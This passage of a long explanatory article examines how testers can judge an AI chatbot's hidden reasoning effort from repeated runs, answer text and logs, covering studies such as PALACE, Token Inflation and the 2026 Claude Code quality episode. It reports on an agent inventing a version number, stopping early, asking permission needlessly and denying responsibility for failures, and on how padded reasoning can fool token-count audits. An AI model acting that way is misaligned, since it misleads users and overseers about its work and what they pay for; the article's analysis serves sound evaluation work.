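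The same arithmetic applies when a tester looks for a failure and doesn't find one. If the chatbot fails at a rate f, the chance of five runs without a failure is (1 − f)⁵, which drops to 5 per cent when f is about 45 per cent. After five such runs, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Runs, all with the same answer | Chance of this if p = 0.9 | Chance of this if p = 0.7 | Highest rate of other answers still allowed (95% confidence) |
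|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | less than 0.1% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | less than 0.1% | 10% |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a limit of 1 per cent requires about 300 clean runs.

The five wrong answers about the medicines show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chatbot gives this answer at least 55 per cent of the time, so the error is typical.

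Comparing the repeatability of two prompts takes many more runs. If one prompt produces its most common answer 90% of the time and another does so 70% of the time, the tester needs about 60 runs of each to detect the difference with the same error limits as in the timing tests. With only five runs of each, the tester would usually miss it.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation in answers comes from deliberate randomness. At each step, the service picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the service always picks the most likely one. Developers can set the temperature for some models, but chat users usually can't.

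A model that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens samples a token 2,000 times, and one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. Two runs may still reach the same final answer through different reasoning.

Answers can differ even at a temperature of zero. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced some of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A service that processes many users' requests in one batch may add the numbers inside the model in a different order depending on the batch's size. This changes the probabilities only slightly,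 but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable, so other people's traffic can change the answer to an identical prompt.

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested in *ReasonBENCH* how much of the variation remains without random draws. They ran GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with three methods for searching through possible solutions, on arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing. At a temperature of zero, scores varied between runs about as much as they did at 0.7, and in several cases more. A temperature of zero therefore doesn't guarantee stable results. However, some of the search methods may make random choices of their own, so the experiment can't show how much of the instability comes from batching, which the paper lists only as a possible cause.

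Web search adds another source of variation. When Jack and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly on the same day, the models often retrieved different websites, so they had different material to answer from. Testers who want to study the model alone should turn search off here too.

### Does more effort bring more agreement?

There is good reason to expect a repeated answer to be a sign of harder thinking, because a model that reasons for longer can catch its own mistakes. On a question with one right answer, a model that is usually right will usually repeat its answer. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, two runs agree at least 90 per cent of the time. But longer reasoning also has more points at which two runs can diverge.

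Potatmitis and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash at several effort settings, running each setting ten times. The tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles and programming to very hard exam questions and sonnets. Higher settings produced more output tokens, but neither reliably better scores nor less variation between runs.

This is weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds. With ten runs per setting, a standard test would detect a change in the standard deviation of scores on a single benchmark only if it roughly doubled or halved. The study also measured variation in a model's total score, which can stay stable even when individual answers change. Xiao (2026), in *Route-Verify-Vote*, ran a version of the open model Qwen 16 times on the same 1,000 reasoning questions. The 15 runs with known scores all got between 68.9 and 72.3 per cent correct, yet any two runs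 gave different answers to between 179 and 248 of the questions (214 on average), with the model getting different questions right each time.

Jack and colleagues compared the answers themselves, using prompts that sought shopping advice for businesses and consumers, such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships). They ran each of 50 prompts 30 times at low effort and 30 times at high effort on both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search on, for a total of 6,000 runs. For each pair of runs, they calculated the overlap in recommended brands by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number of different brands across the two lists. Two lists of five brands that share four have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

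| Average overlap between two runs of the same prompt | GPT-5.4 mini, low | GPT-5.4 mini, high | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | Claude Sonnet 4.6, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands recommended | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Brands mentioned at all | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Websites retrieved | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Higher effort made GPT's recommendations slightly more repeatable and Claude's slightly less so. The difference between the two models was larger than either change. Higher effort did make Claude's choice of websites noticeably more repeatable, but not its recommendations.

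Differences of a few hundredths are too small to rely on here. Jack and colleagues had two other models pick out the brands in each reply, and the two agreed only moderately, so some of the apparent instability may come from those models. Oddly, a low-effort list and a high-effort list from the same model overlapped more (0.59 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude) than two lists from the same setting, which shouldn't happen if both figures come from the same calculation. Still, if high effort made recommendations much more repeatable, the table would show it.

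The prompt's wording mattered far more. When Jack and colleagues changed only the phrasing, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM", the overlap fell to 0.29. Adding a requirement, such as a country or a company size, reduced it to about 0.14. Higher effort changed the overlap by no more than 0.05 in either direction where they tested it on the reworded prompts. A tester who changes a few words between runs could therefore mistake the effect of wording for a difference in reasoning.

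A request to recommend software has no single correct answer, so extra reasoning can't make every run converge on one. Jack and colleagues make this point about their own results, and accept that reasoning may well reduce variation in mathematics. The medicines question lies in between, because whether two drugs interact is a matter of fact, but whether to call the combination "safe" is partly a judgement.

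Generating many answers and taking a vote is one way of spending more computation that clearly makes answers more repeatable. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the more common one 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five runs gives that answer 84 per cent of the time. The chance that two such votes agree is 73 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for two single runs. In Xiao's tests, the standard deviation of the total score was 0.81 percentage points for single runs, 0.32 for votes over 32 runs and 0.10 for votes over 512. A chat service that took such votes in the background would give steadier answers because of the extra work. But its user would see only the steady answers, which could equally come from an easy question and a single run.

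### When longer reasoning goes with less agreement

The effort setting shows only how much effort was requested. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also looked at how much effort models spent, and found that a model's errors become less consistent as its reasoning gets longer.

The study, from a research programme run by Anthropic, divides a model's error into two parts:

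error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the mistakes are always the same and approaches 1 as nearly all of the error becomes variance.

They calculated this share in several ways, with similar results. One of them, based on a measure called the Brier score, has a direct link to repeatability. If a model picks one option in each run, the share becomes

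(1 − A) / (2E),

where A is the chance that two runs agree and E is the chance that a run is wrong. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time. If it always makes the same mistake in the other runs, A is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and variance accounts for 0.48 / 1.2, or 40 per cent, of the error. If it instead spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, A falls to 0.28 and the share rises to 60 per cent. So at equal accuracy, a larger share of variance means less agreement between runs.

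Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, programming tasks and questions about a model's attitude to its own safety, such as whether it would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by average reasoning length. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error on questions that drew longer reasoning.

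When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run. This example was chosen because it was among the most variable. A screenshot of one answer would suggest a settled attitude that the model doesn't have.

#### Is it just that hard questions take longer?

Question difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent answers. Models reason longer on hard questions and also guess more on them, so length and inconsistency would rise together even if neither affected the other. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, and accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

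To deal with this, they compared answers to the same question, splitting the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The long half had a substantially larger share of variance than the short half, but about the same accuracy. Splitting the programming runs by the number of actions the model took gave a similar result. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because each question contributed equally to both halves.

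The comparison still has weaknesses. For the science questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each, so the runs were not all repeats of the same prompt. Some sets may have led to both longer reasoning and different answers. They did not vary the examples this way for the programming tasks, so that result is cleaner, but it is based on counts of actions, not reasoning tokens.

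Another explanation is that, on some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible answer, while longer arguments can lead to several. Long runs would then disagree more often whichever model did the reasoning. A model may also reason for longer because a run has gone badly and it is unsure, in which case the trouble causes the length. Splitting the runs by length doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under all of them, matching answers are no sign that the reasoning was long.

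Raising the setting had a different effect. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved, and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula above, both changes mean more agreement. A higher setting therefore probably made answers to these questions somewhat more repeatable, as expected when there is one right answer. But this effect was much smaller than the difference between short and long runs at the same setting.

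Agreement between runs can therefore rise when users request more effort but fall when the model uses more effort, even in the same study and on the same questions. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which effect they are seeing.

#### The dispute over what the result means

In a summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues present the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have objected that the measure can't support this conclusion.

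One problem with the measure is that it describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake scores 0.99, close to the maximum, although it behaves almost identically in every run. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Another problem is that a model may repeat a mistake because it lacks some knowledge, and this counts as bias even though the model isn't pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues reply to the first point that they mean to separate the type of error from the error rate. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it leaves a large gap between test questions and the goals of future systems. The narrower finding, that longer runs agree less, doesn't depend on this dispute.

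### What repeatability does track

Repeatability depends heavily on how easy the question is for the model. Xiao ran each of 1,000 questions 16 times with the same model, instructions and settings. The model gave the same answer every time on 457 questions, but on 90 others the most common answer came up at most two more times than the second most common. Xiao then ran another 16 tests on each of the 201 questions where this gap was six or fewer. The most common answer changed on 29 of the 90 closest questions (about a third), compared with 4 of the other 111 (about 4 per cent). Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that the next run may give a different answer, though it is little guide to how the model reached its earlier answers.

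More capable models also tend to give more consistent answers. Potatmitis and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same OpenAI models and found that the larger version scored higher and varied less. If a chat service moves a tester to a stronger model, the answers may become more consistent without any increase in reasoning.

Memorised answers may be the most misleading case. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet seemed to have memorised the two competition solutions, and a model is likely to give a memorised answer nearly every time. It is just as likely to repeat a false claim that was common in its training text, which could well explain five wrong answers about two household medicines.

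Refusals can be just as uniform. If an automated filter blocks a dangerous question, the user gets a refusal every time, and the model may not have reasoned about the question. Models also learn stock phrases for sensitive topics, such as the advice to consult a pharmacist. If a tester gets ten matching replies of either kind, the match reflects a consistent rule or habit and isn't evidence that the model thought harder.

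How often answers repeat also depends on their format. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", two runs agree at least half the time even if the model answers at random. With four options the minimum is 25 per cent, and with an open question it is close to zero. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly answered eight fixed questions about each of two research papers on microbes and cancer. It gave the same answer in every run for 11 of the 16 questions, and 443 of its 480 responses (92.3 per cent) were stable. The open-ended recommendations in Jack and colleagues' study overlapped by only 50 to 61 per cent. Because the answer formats, tasks and models all differed, this gap is not evidence of a difference in effort. On several of the unstable questions, GPT-5 alternated between the answer most experts gave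 and that of the one expert who disagreed, so some of its variation reflected real ambiguity.

A tester can partly separate these causes by changing the question. Swapping the order of the two medicines, or naming them by active ingredient instead of brand, doesn't change the correct answer. If the chatbot's answer changes, it probably depended on the exact wording. If the answer stays the same, the model's tendency to give it is more general, but could still come from memory.

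### An attempt with ChatGPT alone

*Can Cities Have Personalities?* (Khurshudov, November 2026) is a rare example of repeated testing through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Khurshudov gave ChatGPT a written portrait of a city and had it rate 24 statements about the city's character on a scale from −4 to 4. Each run used a fresh conversation with GPT-6 set to Instant, Medium or High.

There were 18 runs for Tokyo, six at each setting. Two runs at the same setting gave exactly the same rating 85.4 per cent of the time, and ratings within one point of each other 98.7 per cent of the time. This agreement is high for a nine-point scale, but the figures combine all three settings, so they don't show whether High was more repeatable than Instant. The 1,075 comparisons also come from only 18 conversations, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

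For most of the other cities, Khurshudov ran each setting once. Across five of them, ratings from different settings matched 77.8 per cent of the time. This figure has no baseline, because single runs can't show how often two runs at High would have matched. Khurshudov acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of effort from ordinary variation between runs, yet still describes the method as relatively insensitive to the setting. That is a reasonable description of these runs, but it doesn't show how much the model reasoned in any of them.

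The Tokyo runs also suggest that fresh conversations may not be independent. Twelve of the later sessions produced the same 24 ratings. Even if each rating had a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same, 12 independent sessions would all produce that set only about 6 per cent of the time. Either the model was almost perfectly consistent by then, or the sessions were not independent, for example because the service carried something over from earlier conversations. Khurshudov could not identify the cause from the replies. If the sessions did influence one another, the calculations for five or ten matching answers no longer hold, and 12 identical replies may provide little more evidence than one. Turning off memory removes one possible link between conversations, but a chat user can't check for others.

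## Can the amount of hidden reasoning be predicted from the answer's text?

A tester who has only a screenshot of the answer about the two medicines can't time it, but the question and answer still give some indication of how much the model reasoned, mainly because models tend to use more reasoning tokens on harder questions. Difficulty is only loosely related to token use, though. When *OckBench* (2025) compared nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use varied widely on the problems the models rarely solved.

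In July 2025, Wang and colleagues published PALACE, a method that estimates the number of reasoning tokens from only the question and the visible answer. They designed it to check bills, since customers must rely on the provider's count of hidden tokens.

### How PALACE makes an estimate

PALACE learns from examples that each contain a question, an answer and the full reasoning that led to the answer, so the length of the reasoning is known. The mathematics, programming and medical examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning. The general examples came from a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

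The predictor is a small language model with one to three billion parameters. It first trains on the general examples. Further training on each subject then produces a module, a set of adjustments to the predictor's parameters. When a new question arrives, a separate classifier assigns it to a subject, and PALACE loads that subject's module.

The predictor then receives a prompt containing the question, the answer and the length of each in tokens. It reasons step by step about how much work the problem would have taken and ends with a number. During the subject training, each prediction earns

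reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted − true| / true).

If the true length is 3,000 tokens, a prediction of 2,400 scores 0.8, and a prediction of 6,000 or more scores 0. The predictor makes several attempts at each example, and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that example more likely.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 33 per cent of the true length, so for an answer that took 3,000 reasoning tokens, any prediction from about 2,000 to 4,000 counts. Their headline figure of 63.81 per cent is for mathematics, with PALACE built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When built on LLaMA3.2-1B, another small open model, PALACE got only 43.48 per cent of the mathematics predictions right.

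The table compares the results of the Qwen2.5-1.5B predictor with those of a simple neural network whose only inputs were the lengths of the question and the answer. The paper prints the errors without a unit, but they are evidently percentages.

| Subject | Correct: PALACE | Correct: lengths only | Average error per answer: PALACE | Average error per answer: lengths only | Error in the total: PALACE | Error in the total: lengths only |
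|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 67.9% | 18.4% | 26.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 27.1% | 36.5% | 87.5% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 45.0% | 48.5% | 87.4% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 45.0% | 33.6% | 79.0% | 16.7% | 1.4% |

The 88 per cent for general questions is high partly because their reasoning lengths don't vary much. About three fifths took between 500 and 1,100 tokens. If the lengths are spread fairly evenly within that range, a fixed guess of 740 tokens would be right about 55 per cent of the time. In mathematics, where the middle three fifths run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the best fixed guess would be right only about 30 per cent of the time. PALACE therefore improves on a fixed guess by roughly 33 percentage points in both subjects.

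In medicine, a fixed guess of about 800 tokens would be right around half the time, so PALACE improves on it by only about 10 percentage points. This result is discouraging for the tester with the medicines, although the medical examples were diagnostic problems, not questions about drug interactions.

### Why totals are easier than single answers

When a predictor guesses too high on some answers and too low on others, the errors partly cancel in the total. Suppose 100 answers took 3,000 reasoning tokens each, and the predictions are typically off by 1,200 tokens, or 40 per cent, in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 1,200 × √100 = 12,000 tokens, or 4 per cent of the true total of 300,000.

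The network given only the lengths is an extreme case. In mathematics, its estimates were off by an average of 87 per cent for individual answers but by only 2 per cent for the total. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned the overall distribution of lengths in the data. That is enough to estimate a total accurately, but it helps little in finding the answers that took the most reasoning.

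Adding up more answers doesn't cancel out errors that are mostly in the same direction. PALACE's totals were worse than the simple network's in every subject, so its predictions were probably mostly too high or mostly too low. The reward used in training may be part of the reason. Suppose a type of question takes 1,000 tokens half the time and 3,000 the other half, and nothing in the text shows which. Predicting 1,000 every time earns an average reward of 0.67, while predicting the true average of 2,000 earns 0.33. Training would favour the lower prediction, and the total would be half its real value. This explanation is untested because the published errors don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

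An accurate estimate of the total hidden reasoning across many answers could help a tester compare 100 questions about common medicines with 100 about rare ones, provided that any bias in the estimates is the same for both sets. It does not show how much reasoning went into the single answer in a screenshot.

Chance also limits how accurate a prediction can be. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to the same models repeatedly and found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Their attempt to predict a question's cost from the costs of similar questions worked poorly for the models that varied most. If one run uses twice as many reasoning tokens as another and the answers look alike, no single prediction can be within 33 per cent of both. A twofold difference is not unusual, at least for agents. *How Do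 AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran coding agents four times on each problem, and the most expensive run generally used about twice as many total tokens as the cheapest.

### What a chat-only tester lacks

To build something like PALACE for ChatGPT, a tester would need many ChatGPT answers with known reasoning lengths, and the chat window doesn't show those lengths. PALACE's published results can't replace this data because they come from DeepSeek-R1 and the model distilled from it.

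Estimates based on one model can be badly wrong for another. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same competition problem about a lottery. Both solved it correctly in much the same way, in answers of 562 and 586 tokens respectively, but GPT-5.2 had used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 11,749. A predictor trained only on GPT-5.2 would have had almost no chance of estimating how much Gemini had reasoned from its answer.

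The effort setting causes a similar problem within one model, and PALACE's prompt doesn't include it. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up 76.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's spending on generated tokens at "high" effort on a set of difficult science questions, and 85.5 per cent at the next level up. Reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, so the model wrote about 3.3 reasoning tokens per answer token at the lower level and 5.9 at the higher one. The median share across all the study's reasoning runs was 94.7 per cent, or about 18 reasoning tokens per answer token. A tester therefore can't estimate hidden reasoning by multiplying the answer's length by a standard factor.

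Wang and colleagues expect providers to release the training examples. A tester with developer access could instead collect reasoning counts through the programming interface, but would need a separate set for each model and effort level. The chat service's instructions could still make its answers differ from those collected this way. Running a few dozen questions similar to the one under test would at least show whether longer answers go with more reasoning in that model.

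Another way to check a token count is to examine some or all of the hidden text. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the provider split its hidden reasoning into blocks and convert the tokens and blocks into numerical fingerprints. The provider combines these into a single code and gives it to an independent auditor, so that it can't change the fingerprints later. The auditor then requests a sample of the fingerprints and checks that they match the code and that the reasoning behind them is relevant to the answer. This requires the provider's active cooperation, and chat users can't run the check themselves because they receive neither the code nor the fingerprints.

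### When a longer answer raises the estimate

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that neither CoIn nor PALACE establishes how many tokens a model generated. CoIn accepted reasoning that the researchers had padded with copies of itself, even when this raised the token count by an average of 1,469 per cent. The paper objects to PALACE because the same question and answer can go with reasoning of very different lengths, so a plausible estimate doesn't establish the actual length.

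PALACE's estimate also depends on how the answer is written. In one test, a separate model, Qwen3-14B, rewrote existing answers in eight styles, including formal, casual, concise, verbose and long, with instructions to keep the meaning and add no facts. The original reasoning was already finished, so rewriting couldn't change its length. Yet the long versions raised PALACE's estimate by 30.30 per cent on average, and the verbose ones by 16.62 per cent. Among the nine versions of each answer, including the original, the long version had the highest estimate 58 per cent of the time and the original 3 per cent. If style made no difference, each would have the highest estimate about 11 per cent of the time.

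Adding the single word "boxed" to the end of an answer, where it had no meaning, raised the estimate by 82 tokens on average, perhaps because written solutions to mathematics problems often put the final result in a box.

Even on general reasoning questions, where it had done best, PALACE didn't distinguish answers that were long because the problem was hard from those that were long because of their style. Hoque and colleagues had changed the answers deliberately, to show how a dishonest provider could justify an inflated bill. In unaltered answers, like those PALACE was trained on, length may still be a useful clue to the amount of reasoning. They also tested only general reasoning questions, so the 30 per cent figure may not hold in other subjects.

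Honest chat services also change the style of answers, through their standing instructions or a user's preferences. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested hidden changes that a provider could make to lengthen visible answers. On four open models, these changes made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A user who has no normal answer to compare with can't tell from the length alone that anything has changed.

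A person who takes a long or polished answer as a sign of effort is estimating hidden reasoning from the text, as PALACE does, but usually without having seen any true reasoning lengths. A model can write a 400-word answer about the medicines without any hidden reasoning, even one with headings, an account of how the liver processes each drug and a list of precautions. A longer answer may even go with less hidden reasoning, if the model put its working in the visible reply.

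A short answer is also weak evidence that the model didn't reason. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet's visible replies to the 2026 competition problems were short final answers, but nearly all the tokens it generated were hidden.

Users also can't tell from a correct answer how much reasoning went into it. Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Similarly, a user with a correct answer doesn't know whether the model needed its extra reasoning.

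Requesting the same format each time, as in the timing tests, also reduces the influence of style. Testers can check how much of an answer's length comes from the request by asking about the medicines in several fresh conversations with "answer in one sentence" and in several more with "explain in detail". If the answer grows from 20 words to 400 while the silent wait stays about the same, the extra words are not a sign of extra reasoning.

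## What happened when users measured reasoning in Claude Code from outside?

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, tried to prove from the outside that Claude had begun to reason less. Anthropic then disclosed some of the changes it had made and when, so this is a rare chance to check outside estimates against a provider's own account.

These users had far more data than a chat window shows, because Claude Code saves a log of every session on the user's computer. The log lists the prompts, each file the model reads or edits, and each stretch of reasoning, stored as a "thinking block".

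According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint with Anthropic on the software site GitHub on 2 April, calling Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. The same figures appear in a longer report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), by the programmer Ben Vanik (username benvanik). Vanik had Claude analyse its own logs and write the report. Its measurements have value as evidence, unlike the model's closing plea for its ability to think.

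### Measuring text that nobody can read

When Anthropic hides the reasoning, each thinking block still contains a "signature", a long string that contains the encrypted reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature and no text in the logs. Encryption hides the content of the reasoning but not its length, because the encrypted string gets longer as the model thinks more, as Matthew Green observed in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*.

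Vanik's logs ran from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contained 17,871 thinking blocks in 6,852 session files. For the 7,146 blocks logged with both a signature and readable reasoning, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971, so signature length accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in the length of the readable text. Signature length was therefore a much better proxy than response time was in the 2024 test of GPT-4o. For the other 10,725 blocks, the analysis estimated the length of the missing text from the signature, at one character of reasoning for about every 2.65 characters of signature.

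| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February (baseline) | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | −73% |

Claude Code showed the reasoning in every session until 4 March, so the 67 per cent fall by late February doesn't depend on the signatures. The users needed the signatures only to track the reasoning after Anthropic began to hide it.

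The real fall in block length may have been larger than the table shows. If part of every signature is fixed overhead, the conversion counts that part as reasoning, which inflates short blocks proportionally more than long ones. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Did I catch Claude cheating*, Anthropic summarises any thinking beyond roughly the first 500 tokens, so the readable text may also have been condensed for the long early blocks but complete for the short later ones.

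A bigger problem is that the table describes the typical block of reasoning, while effort is the total for an answer. If a model splits the same reasoning into three equal blocks with tool calls in between, the typical block shrinks by two thirds but the total stays the same. The median also leaves out turns without reasoning, because they have no block to measure.

The baseline is also weak. It covers only ten days, because Claude had deleted Vanik's earlier logs, which held much of his work. The typical length of all the blocks from before 8 March was about 550 to 600 characters, so the long blocks of early February must be a small minority. Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint was about, came out in February, so at least the first two days of the baseline came from an earlier model.

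### Fewer files read before each edit

Vanik also measured what the model did with its tools and how often he had to step in.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
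| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" in the visible output. Vanik interprets them as contradictions that longer hidden reasoning would have resolved before the model replied.

The report overstates the change in the first row by calling it a 70 per cent reduction in research. As a share of all tool calls, reads fell by a third, from 46.5 to 31.0 per cent, while edits more than doubled, from 7.1 to 15.4 per cent. The same model would produce a similar pattern if a programmer moved from exploring a codebase to writing new code. The second row is better evidence, since a careful model should read a file before editing it at any stage of a project.

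The ratio was also unstable from week to week. It fell from 21.8 files read per edit in the week of 26 January, which had only a few days of data, to 6.3 a week later. This was the largest drop in the series, and it came before the fall in reasoning that was supposed to explain the decline.

Vanik had also written a script that searched the model's output for set phrases and stepped in when the model tried to stop early, asked for permission to continue or denied responsibility for a failure. It stepped in 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script did not exist yet. Searching the February logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison.

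The behavioural signs probably reveal more about requested effort than about reasoning length. Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (July 2026) explains that the effort level also controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes in a task before checking in with the user. A lower setting should therefore mean fewer reads and more requests for permission, even if the hidden reasoning stays the same length.

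### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded on GitHub and on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model thought, and made replies faster because the service no longer had to produce summaries. He suggested that when Claude analysed the logs, it might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning.

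Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the 67 per cent fall. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, had become the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. On 3 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, which it considered the best compromise between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. A dialog in the program announced this change, but one forum user wrote that they had missed it until output quality "nosedived".

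The fall had already happened by late February, so the March change can't explain it. Of the two, only adaptive thinking fits the dates.

Another user, who had chosen high effort, then sent Cherny the IDs of five problem sessions. Cherny checked them in Anthropic's internal records and confirmed that every request had been sent at high effort. The model had generated no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a software version number and a list of packages, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off while the company investigated.

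This comes closest in the episode to answering the tester with the medicines, because it shows that a model can skip reasoning at a high setting and then confidently invent a fact. But it comes from only five sessions, which the user picked because they went badly. The same user switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported similar problems, while another user found that doing so made "a huge amount of difference".

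### Anthropic's account of 23 April

Three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes.

The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic dates to 4 March, a day later than Cherny did. Users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. The company now called the lower default the wrong tradeoff and had restored the higher one on 7 April.

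The second was a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

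| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text gradually disappears from the logs |
| 26 March | Bug starts deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7 April | Default effort goes back up |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16 April | Instruction to write less takes effect |
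| 20 April | Anthropic removes the instruction |

Anthropic said the programming interface and the system that runs the models were unaffected. The faults were in Claude Code and two related products, which send requests to the same models.

### Which inferences were right?

The users were right that the product had become worse, and their evidence showed it before Anthropic's did. Willison (2026), an independent developer and blogger, concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Anthropic had started to investigate in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

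They were probably also right that the model was reasoning less per block by late February. Cherny offered causes for the fall and did not dispute that there was one. Its size is unconfirmed because Anthropic has not published figures for how much the model reasoned before and after 9 February. Anthropic's April account does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, and the earliest change it lists came in March. So either Anthropic did not consider the February change harmful, or the investigation Cherny mentioned had not found enough to include.

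The claim that the decline tracked the hiding of the reasoning is weakly supported. Vanik notes that users independently reported worse quality on 8 March, the day the share of hidden blocks passed 50 per cent. But the default effort had dropped only four or five days earlier, so the matching date can't separate the effects of the two changes. Vanik's own estimates support Cherny, since the typical block was 560 characters just before the reasoning disappeared and 600 afterwards. Cherny's suggestion that Claude had misread the missing text doesn't explain the main result, though, because that fall happened while the text was still visible.

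The users still had good reason to be suspicious. They lost their direct view of the reasoning just after the default effort fell, and Vanik's report included a request that Anthropic provide a count of thinking tokens so that users could check for themselves. The display changes also caused problems for Anthropic, because one of them masked the bug of 26 March in most sessions and helped to delay its discovery.

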